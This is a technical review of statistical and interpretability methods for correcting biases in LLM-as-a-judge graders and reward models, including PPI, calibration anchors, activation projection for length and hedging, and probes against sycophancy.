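The good grader needs about 100 labels because its raw score is only four points off, and a correction has to be fairly precise to improve on that. If the true rate were 50%, the two kinds of mistake would cancel, and the correction could only add noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one.

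### Getting more from the same labels

Anyone with 200 human labels could also ignore the grader and report the share of those 200 answers that people marked correct. At a true rate of 50%, this gives an interval of ±0.07, which is narrower than the ±0.09 from the corrected grader in the example.

If a grader's two error rates are equal, the Rogan-Gladen correction can beat human labels alone only if the grader is right more than about 85% of the time and the true rate isn't close to 0% or 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

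One way to narrow the interval is to choose which kind of anchor to collect. When most of a model's answers are wrong, uncertainty about specificity matters more, so anchors that people marked incorrect are worth more. The paper recommends starting with a pilot of about 10 anchors of each kind and then dividing the full set so that

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}$$

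In the example with a raw pass rate of 60%, the best split of 200 labels is 107 to 93, so adapting the split makes almost no difference. If the same grader passed only 42% of answers, corresponding to a true rate of 20%, the rule would give a split of 141 to 59. This would narrow the interval from ±0.12 to ±0.10, which would take about 270 labels with an even split. But annotators find out whether an answer is correct only by labelling it, so a developer can control the split only with another source of answers whose correctness is already known or easy to guess.

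A larger improvement comes from prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. PPI measures the grader's average error on a random sample of human-labelled answers and subtracts it from the grader's average on the unlabelled answers. Suppose the grader passes 60% of the unlabelled answers. In a labelled sample of 200, it passes 62% and people pass 52%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is ten points too high, so PPI corrects the 60% to 50%.

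A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ on the grader:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_{\text{labelled}})$$

*h̄* is the human pass rate on the labelled sample, and the two *ḡ* terms are the grader's pass rates on the unlabelled answers and on the labelled sample. With λ = 1 the estimate is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The method sets λ to give the narrowest confidence interval, so with enough labels, a useless grader doesn't make the interval wider than it would be with the human labels alone.

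Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples when the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population. For pass-or-fail grades, they also showed that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance possible for any such method. The table applies their formulas to the grader in the example, with 200 labels, a true rate of 50% and unlimited test answers.

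| How the 200 labels are used | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.090 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| PPI | ±0.060 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±0.055 |

A developer without a grader would need 320 human labels to match PPI++. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worst because it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of labelled answers that people marked correct.

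### When the anchors and the test items differ

That discarded information is misleading if the labelled answers are easier or harder than the ones a developer wants to evaluate. Suppose a new model is right 50% of the time, and the grader in the example passes 60% of its answers. If the developer reuses labelled answers from a weaker model that was right 25% of the time, the grader would pass 45% of them, which is 20 points too many, so PPI would subtract 20 points from the new model's score and estimate 40%. If the labelled answers come from a model that was right 75% of the time, the grader's average error would be zero and PPI would leave the estimate at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 50% in both cases, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

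*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured this trade-off with a related method that converts a grader's continuous scores into expected human labels. About 51% of the labels in the test set were positive. When the share among the anchors was 30% or 70%, the method was off by 14 points in one direction or the other, while the Rogan-Gladen correction's average error stayed below 0.7 points. But when the two sets matched, the continuous method's intervals were nine times narrower than the correction's.

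The Rogan-Gladen correction fails in a different situation, when the grader makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler studied this problem in cases where developers save on labels by calibrating a grader on one model and reusing the correction for others. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 75%. The grader judges A's answers with 65% accuracy and B's with 80%. Their raw pass rates are 56% and 65%, a gap of nine points, although the true gap is five. A correction based on labels for A alone gives A its true 70% but puts B at 100%. The gap grows to 30 points because the correction divides the raw gap by *J*, which is 0.3 for model A.

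Fiedler found the same pattern in simulations. When the true gap was five points and there was a similar mismatch between the models, the shared correction had a larger error than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true value less often.

Sharing a correction between models worked less well in a test on real data. Fiedler had two graders mark Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. In mathematics, each grader's *J* was similar for both models. In biology, however, one of the graders, Mistral Large, had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. With a shared correction, the estimated difference in the models' biology accuracy was confidently negative, although the true difference was positive. Fiedler advises developers to estimate *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction. This check needs labels for every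 model's answers, so sharing saves fewer labels.

### How small a sample can be

Many evaluations have fewer than 100 labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapted PPI to small samples and built it into a software package, evalstats. The package does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15 human labels per condition (each model or prompt being compared). Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition, so comparing four models would take at least 120 labels.

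How much a grader adds to those labels depends on how closely its scores track human ones. If *N*<sub>lab</sub> of *N* items have human labels and ρ is the correlation between grader and human scores, the labels are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

With 300 items and a squared correlation of 0.4 between the grader's scores and the human labels, 30 labels are about as useful as 47 would be without the grader. In Arawjo's simulations, the grader multiplied the value of the labels by about 1.5 at a squared correlation of 0.4 and by about 2.3 at 0.6. Arawjo considers a grader not worth using if its squared correlation is below 0.2.

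One demonstration used 60 simulated items to test whether a set of style rules improved a chatbot's feedback to its users. The rules raised the true quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but they also made the feedback shorter, and the grader favoured long answers. As a result, the raw scores showed almost no difference (−0.08 points). With 15 human labels per condition, the corrected difference was 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over 60 repetitions, the corrected estimate averaged 1.46 points, but it overturned the raw result in only about 63% of them. Correcting with 15 labels per condition therefore removed the bias on average, but often failed to detect the real improvement.

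Arawjo's second demonstration used real student essays. Six AI graders from different companies scored 860 essays on four topics, and their average score agreed with trained human raters at a level conventionally called substantial (a weighted kappa of 0.66). A standard test found a highly significant difference between topics in the graders' scores (*p* = 0.0002), but no significant difference in the human scores for the same essays (*p* = 0.47). On a five-point scale, the graders had overrated essays on one topic by an average of 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test found no significant difference either. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

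High agreement with people doesn't make the correction unnecessary. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, raw scores produced false alarms most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error.

These results assume that developers choose the labelled items at random and tune the grader's prompt on different items. If they adjust the prompt until the grader agrees with the labelled sample, its errors will be smaller on that sample than on other items, and the correction will be too weak.

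### From the average to individual scores

A recalibrated grader can produce an accurate average even if its scores are only weakly related to quality. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI graders' scores with workers' ratings and recalibrated the scores on part of the data. This reduced the error in the average to at most 0.003, but giving every item the same score, without using a grader, did about as well. The graders' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings, so they could narrow the interval around the average by no more than 4.3%.

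Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how many anchors it takes to correct individual scores. The test used 1,700 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Morandi used the average of those four ratings as the reference score, so the experiment involved no human scores. Morandi also simulated the biased grader, generating its scores from the reference scores with a formula that made them too low overall, compressed their range, bent their relationship to the reference scores into a slight S-shape, gave some mid-quality answers a bonus for verbosity and added random noise.

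Morandi compared two corrections on 200 held-out answers. The first is a straight line, α + β*j*, where *j* is the grader's score. With 100 anchors, α was 1.10 and β was 0.86, so a raw score of 3.0 became 3.68. The second uses a small neural network to move each score towards its corrected value in small steps, and it can fit almost any smooth curve.

| Correction | Anchors | Error in the average | Average error per answer | Correlation with reference |
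|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 |
| Straight line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 |
| Neural network | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 |
| Neural network | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 |

With 100 anchors, both methods removed nearly all of the 0.71-point offset and halved the error per answer. Another 1,400 anchors barely helped the straight line. Its average error over 50 repetitions with new random data was 0.387 with 100 anchors and 0.384 with 1,500. The neural network improved by only another 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and that result comes from a single run.

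Morandi argues that the straight line stops improving after about 30 to 50 anchors, but the experiment included no set smaller than 100. Arithmetic supports the estimate, because fitting the line's two numbers to 50 anchors adds only about 2% to the typical error, and more anchors can reduce only that small addition. RBCorr, a method that corrects a model's preference for particular answer options, also needs only about 100 items.

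### Why a straight line stops improving

A straight line has only two adjustable numbers. Adding anchors makes the estimates of those numbers more precise, but the correction is still a straight line. Suppose a grader gives equal numbers of answers a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the average true scores of those three groups are 2.0, 3.6 and 4.0. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and corrects a 3 to 3.2, although the true average for that group is 3.6.

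| Grader's score | True average | Best straight line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |

The errors cancel, so the overall average is right. But every answer with a raw score of 3 still gets 0.4 points too little on average, and a million anchors would give the same line. In general, if the true relationship is

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid j] = a + bj + g(j)$$

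where *g* is the curved part, the fitted line absorbs whatever portion of *g* happens to be straight and leaves the rest as a permanent error.

A separate correction for each score would remove the error in this example, but it would need enough anchors at every score. The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly as corrections become more detailed. The multi-grade version of the Rogan-Gladen correction requires estimating how often the grader confuses each grade with every other, which means 30 rates for six grades, compared with two rates for two grades. In a simulation of conference reviews with 200 anchors, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found that this correction moved the estimated number of "weak accept" papers from 312 to 265, closer to the true number of 250, but the corrected estimate varied about five times as much from run to run as the uncorrected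 one.

Morandi chose the S-shape in the simulated grader because a straight line can't fit it, so the experiment shows that saturation happens but not how large its effect is with real graders. If a real grader's errors are nearly linear, the extra 1,400 labels would be wasted. Morandi suggests starting with the straight line and checking whether the remaining errors follow a pattern before collecting more labels. If β is below about 0.3, the grader's scores barely follow the reference, and fixing the grader's prompt is a better use of time.

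Even with 1,500 anchors, the neural network was off by 0.32 points per answer. Much of this error is random noise in the simulated scores, which no correction can remove. Some also comes from the verbosity bonus, because both methods use only the grader's score and so correct a padded answer and a concise answer with the same 3.5 in the same way. Both methods also keep answers in the same order as their raw scores, so they are useful for reporting scores but not for choosing between answers.

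### Correcting each group separately

A correction needs more information than the score to treat padded and concise answers differently. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) introduces CaLLM, a method for graders that compare two answers and state how confident they are in their choice. It defines a bias as a gap between that confidence and how often people make the same choice within a group of similar pairs. For example, a grader might be 80% confident in the longer answer in pairs where people choose it only 60% of the time.

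CaLLM uses the grader's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, taken from a language model's internal activations. An algorithm repeatedly searches the labelled pairs for groups where the confidence doesn't match human choices, and corrects the confidence in those groups. Developers don't have to specify the groups in advance, but they can add known ones, such as pairs where the first answer is longer. CaLLM can change which answer wins because two pairs with the same raw confidence can get different corrections.

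The paper fitted CaLLM's correction on four-fifths of each of five datasets and tested it on the rest. The grader was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. The position columns give the calibration error that remains in the worst group when pairs are divided by which answer came first. The accuracy columns compare CaLLM with the best of four other bias-correction methods and the uncorrected grader.

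| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Position error, groups not given | Position error, groups given | Accuracy, best alternative | Accuracy, CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 64% | 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% | 65% | 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% | 66% | 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% | 88% | 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% | 81% | 81% |

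The errors are larger on the smaller datasets, but this doesn't reliably show how many labels CaLLM needs, because the datasets contain different kinds of prompts and the measure is noisier with fewer test pairs. On MT-Bench, chance could explain the remaining error. A better test would fit the correction on random subsets of different sizes from one large dataset.

Some of the improvement in accuracy may also have little to do with correcting bias. With tens of thousands of labels and a description of both answers, the algorithm can learn what people prefer in general, much as a reward model does. Several of the alternatives in the comparison used no human labels.

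Telling CaLLM about known groups was effective and required no extra labels. For length, it cut the remaining error by 43% to 49% on the three largest datasets.

### Groups missing from the anchors

A correction can look perfect overall and still leave a large bias in a group it has no information about. Suppose a grader is always 50% confident in the first answer, while people choose the first answer on 60% of medical questions and 40% of legal ones. If the data contain equal numbers of both, the grader is exactly right on average, so a correction without information about the topic will change nothing, however many labels it gets. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that this kind of error can remain even after perfect calibration, and that adding the missing group label to the correction makes the error fixable.

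The label only helps if the anchors include enough examples of the group. The paper's guarantee weakens as a group gets rarer, and it may not protect groups that are absent from the calibration data at all. If medical questions make up 2% of a grader's work, a random sample of 500 anchors will contain about 10 medical pairs. That is enough to estimate people's preference rate only to within about 30 percentage points, which is too imprecise to correct anything but an extreme bias. Getting within 10 points takes about 100 medical pairs, or 5,000 anchors chosen at random.

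Developers can avoid most of that labeling if they know which groups to worry about. They can label 100 medical pairs directly, estimate the grader's errors separately for each group, and weight the groups by their real frequency when they compute an average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests the same approach for short and long answers, though it leaves the details to future work.

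## Which biases can a few hundred examples remove from inside a reward model?

Recalibration adjusts a grader's scores after it has produced them. Developers who have a copy of the reward model can also change how it computes them. A reward model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand, and usually computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. If the activations already carry information about both quality and length, developers only need to change the weight on length, and a few hundred examples may be enough to find the new weight.

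### Reweighting what the model already knows

The idea comes from image recognition. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that relied on the background of a picture. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and all but 240 of the 4,795 training images show the bird against its usual background. A network trained on this dataset averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

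Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey to test whether the network had learned to recognise birds at all. Accuracy on the worst group rose to about 94%. A network trained without any images of birds on the wrong background also reached about 94%, although it scored only 38.4% on ordinary images. Both networks could recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

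Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced the network's last layer with one trained on about 500 images, with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell to 94.2%, because the background helps identify a bird when most birds appear in their usual habitat. Retraining the entire network from scratch on the same images gave only 35.6% accuracy on the worst group, since 500 images are far too few to learn what a bird looks like.

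Last-layer retraining depends on what the network learned earlier. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the usual pretraining on a large general image collection, it reached only 53.9%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

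### Removing one direction

Fein and colleagues make a smaller change to reward models. Instead of refitting all the final weights, they remove a single direction from the activations. For length, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect contrasting pairs. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each one at greater length. The average solution grew from 171 to 477 words.
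2. Run every solution through the reward model and record the activations at its last token, just before the model computes the score.
3. Average the activations of the long solutions, average those of the short ones, and subtract. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction **p** called a difference-of-means probe.
4. When scoring a new response, measure how far its activations **h** extend along **p**, and subtract that part.

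In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{long}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{short}}\right), \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

The last step is called null-space projection. The number α sets its strength, and α = 1 removes the direction completely.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, one for quality and one for length, with reward weights of 1 and 0.5. A short answer at (2, 0) scores 2. A padded answer at (1.5, 2) is worse, but it ranks higher because it scores 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. Removing the length axis sets both length values to zero, so the scores become 2 and 1.5 and the short answer ranks first.

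If the score is a weighted sum with weights **w**, changing the activations has the same effect as changing the weights:

$$\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \left(\mathbf{w} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p})\,\mathbf{p}\right)^\top\mathbf{h}$$

In the example, projection changes the weights from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0). It is therefore a restricted form of last-layer retraining that can change the weights along only one direction. A developer doesn't have to know the sign of the bias in advance, because the same step would also set a length weight of −0.5 to zero.

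The pairs have to isolate the feature, though. Suppose the long rewrites were also better answers, so that the probe pointed along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projection would then change the weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3). The model would lose more than half its weight on quality and start to penalise length, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not fix this.

### Length, hedging and answer order

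Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork family and share a training procedure, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one is an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. They built most probes from 500 examples per dataset, but used 1,172 for BigBench, which mixes 18 tasks. They made the pairs from questions with known answers and some automatic rewriting, without human preference labels.

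Besides length, they looked at hedging and answer order. The hedging pairs contained the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The answer-order pairs differed in where the correct option appeared in a list.

The table shows each bias before and after projection, in percentage points, with zero as the ideal. The length column is accuracy when the correct answer is wordy minus accuracy when it is concise. The hedging column is the accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged. The last column is the standard deviation of accuracy as the correct option moves between A, B, C and D, averaged over four datasets.

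| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 22.3 → 6.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 9.8 → 9.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 5.4 → 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 8.3 → 6.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 4.5 → 4.6 |

Projection nearly closed DeBERTa's length gap, but it did so by lowering the model's accuracy on wordy answers from 83.7% to 46.6%. Accuracy on concise answers was already no better than guessing, at 49.5%, so length had accounted for nearly all of the model's apparent skill. Three of the newer models became more accurate instead. AllenAI's model recognised wordy correct answers 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and did no worse on concise ones. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five on RewardBench 2, the improvement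 was too small to distinguish from chance.

Projection's clearest success was in reducing the bias against hedging. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could identify the correct answer itself, and 98.6% when it could not. After projection, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. The blanket preference for confident wording had masked a useful difference between questions the model could answer and those it could not. But a good grader should still favour a direct answer when it is right, and this one now chose the hedged version about a third of the time even when it could identify the correct answer.

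Projection greatly reduced answer-order bias only in DeBERTa. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a lettered list, projection made the bias slightly but significantly worse in two cases. One was Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU, where the gap between first and last position grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

### How strong the correction should be

A separate experiment shows that full projection can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would favour high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on those it can't. The table shows the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it could pick out the correct answer.

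| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

DeBERTa's correlation stayed close to zero throughout. Full projection doubled the correlation for both Qwen models but cut it by more than half for both Llama models, which had responded to the labels more appropriately before projection. Half-strength projection harmed none of the models. Choosing the projection strength α therefore requires some questions with known answers, even though building the probe requires no quality judgements.

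The corrections lowered general accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses covering areas such as safety and reasoning, the five models' average score fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction, and it was the same after several corrections were applied at once. Among the newer models, AllenAI's lost the most, at 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe the corrected models as no worse than the originals, but their statistical test allows for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

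### Choosing among 64 answers

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of many answers to the same prompt. To test projection in this setting, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. They built a new length probe from 293 of the prompts, using the two longest answers to each as one group and the two shortest as the other. They tested it on the other 512 prompts and repeated the process on school mathematics problems. They compared projection with the length calibration of Huang and colleagues, which subtracts a trend fitted across all prompts.

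| Average over five reward models | Uncorrected | Global calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Length correlation within a prompt, mathematics | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy of the chosen answer, mathematics | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |
| Win rate against uncorrected choices, AlpacaEval | – | 49.7% | 51.1% |

The correlations are absolute values, and the win rates are adjusted for length. Global calibration cut the correlation across all AlpacaEval answers from 0.32 to 0.04, as intended. But it slightly increased the correlation within a prompt, which is what matters when all the candidates answer the same question.

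Global calibration can create a bias towards short answers when length varies for good reason between prompts. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and requests for a date get short answers with lower scores, but length makes no difference among answers to the same request. A trend fitted to all the answers shows scores rising with length, so subtracting it favours the shorter answer on every prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, global calibration changed the within-prompt correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from +0.09 to −0.23.

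Projection changed the correlations more than it changed the quality of the chosen answers. The entire gain in mathematics came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. On AlpacaEval, the corrected version of AllenAI's model won 46.2% of comparisons against the uncorrected one, significantly below 50%. Before correction, the model's within-prompt length correlation was −0.06, so there was little bias to remove.

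### How many pairs a direction needs

Fein and colleagues never vary the number of probe examples, so their results show that about 500 can be enough but not whether 50 would have worked as well. The best evidence on how many examples are needed comes from research on steering, which adds a direction to a language model's activations to change what it writes. Researchers often compute steering directions as a difference of means too.

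*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how many pairs it takes for such directions to stabilise. For each of 36 behaviours, it computed a direction in Llama 2 7B from 500 pairs and compared it with directions computed from smaller random subsets of those pairs, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. The directions stabilised fastest for behaviours whose individual pairs pointed roughly the same way.

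A rough calculation turns this into an amount of leftover bias. Let *c* be the cosine similarity between a typical single pair's difference and the true direction. If the pairs' errors are independent and unrelated to the model's other weights, the share of the bias that survives projection with *n* pairs is about

$$\frac{v}{n+v}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{c^2}-1$$

| Pairs | Bias left, consistent pairs (*c* = 0.4) | Bias left, scattered pairs (*c* = 0.2) |
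|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 32% |
| 150 | 3% | 14% |
| 500 | 1% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | 1% |

By this estimate, 500 pairs are enough to remove nearly all the bias a single direction can remove. The steering results come from a language model that writes text, so reward models may differ. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that steering kept improving as the number of contrasting examples grew, partly because directions from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent.

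Fein and colleagues found that much more of the length bias remained than sampling error would explain. About a quarter of the gap remained in three of the newer models, and nearly three-quarters in Skywork-Llama-8B. One possible reason is that a model can represent length along several directions. To check, they trained a simple classifier to tell long solutions from short ones using the activations, removed the direction it found, and trained another classifier on what was left. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random long solution above a random short one, so 0.5 is guessing.

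| Reward model | AUC before | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Removing the first direction left a good deal of information about length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Removing a second direction might help, but using another thousand pairs to estimate the first would not. In AllenAI's model, almost no information about length remained, yet there was still a gap of 6.4 points. Part of that gap may be justified if the automatic rewriting introduced mistakes into some of the long solutions.

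### Why sycophancy resisted

The same procedure failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues built the pairs from questions in which the user suggests an answer. One response in each pair agreed with the suggestion, and the other gave a different answer. Projecting out the resulting direction should have made the models reward agreement less.

Agreeing with the user isn't always a mistake, so they measured agreement in two situations. Agreement is harmful when the reward model would have chosen the right answer alone but switches to the user's wrong one. It is helpful when the model would have been wrong alone but switches to the user's correct answer. The table gives the rate of each before and after projection, averaged over four datasets.

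| Reward model | Harmful agreement | Helpful agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

On average, harmful agreement fell by about 6 points and helpful agreement by 24. The worst case was AllenAI's model on school mathematics, where helpful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6% and harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

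Some loss was unavoidable because, in both situations, the user contradicts the answer the model would have chosen. Suppose the model's own choice leads the user's suggestion by 1 point, but agreement with the user is worth 1.5. The user's suggestion then wins whether it is right or wrong, and removing the 1.5 points reverses the outcome in both cases. To keep only the helpful switches, the model would have to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, but if it could, it would usually have chosen the right answer in the first place. At best, the model's activations might show how uncertain it was.

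Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one. Its AUC was close to chance in four of the five models, between 0.49 and 0.61, and 0.77 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, the least sycophantic of the five. More examples of agreement would not have helped, because the direction they define includes agreement with both wrong and correct suggestions.

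On this basis, the paper divides biases into simple ones, which a single direction captures well enough to remove, and complex ones, which are entangled with useful information. It classes length, hedging and answer order as simple, and sycophancy and a preference for the writing style of particular language models as complex. To measure the style preference, Fein and colleagues calculated how much more likely each of ten language models was than the others to produce a given response, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37.

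The evidence that style is a complex bias is weaker than the evidence that sycophancy is one. A classifier could detect style with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.85, and projecting out one direction lowered this to between 0.53 and 0.62. Answer order, a supposedly simple bias, started as low as 0.64 in one model. A low AUC also doesn't predict that projection will fail. DeBERTa's AUC for answer order was only 0.65, yet projection worked better on that bias in DeBERTa than in any other model, so a developer would have to try the correction and measure the result.

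### Teaching a probe which agreement is wrong

An earlier attempt on sycophancy built the distinction into the training examples. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe as a classifier on the activations of a reward model, using 398 labelled examples, a fifth of which they held back for testing. They didn't remove the probe's direction. They multiplied its sycophancy score *S* by a constant and subtracted the result from the reward:

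$$\hat{R} = R - \lambda S$$

Their first 100 examples were survey questions on matters of opinion, where they labelled agreeing with the user as sycophantic. A probe trained only on these penalised all agreement, including agreement that the Earth is round. So they added 100 examples about film reviews, in which the user says whether a review is positive or negative. Here they labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The remaining examples were open-ended questions and comments on poems.

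The final probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly. Papadatos and Freedman then had a chatbot write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the one with the highest reward. They compared the tone of comments written after the user said they liked the poem with that of comments written after the user said they disliked it. With the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the difference in tone grew as the number of comments per poem increased, but with the penalty it shrank. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the difference even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

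A poem has no correct verdict, so this test could not detect a loss of helpful agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found such a loss in Llama 3 8B. Buchan gave the model both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took. Steering it away from agreement cut its agreement on those seven topics by 89%, but also cut by 14% its agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Moon landing was real. Tests that present only false claims would have missed this, because the model rarely agreed with those anyway.

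Buchan found that the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, but steering with a single direction computed from both kinds together affected both. Using a separate direction for each kind can work better. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for agreeing with false claims and another for agreeing with true ones. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were almost identical (cosine similarity 0.99). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to 0.07, and steering along one direction there barely changed the other kind of agreement. From layer 30 onwards, the directions partly realigned.

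Fein and colleagues took their activations from the final layer, where the two kinds of agreement may be hard to separate. A probe from the middle layers, built by contrasting harmful with helpful agreement, might work better on a reward model. But Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions that the model could answer unaided in their main experiments, although they also checked their findings on a benchmark without that restriction. Their main result suggests a way to stop a model from giving up correct answers, but it provides little evidence about cases where the user knows more than the model.

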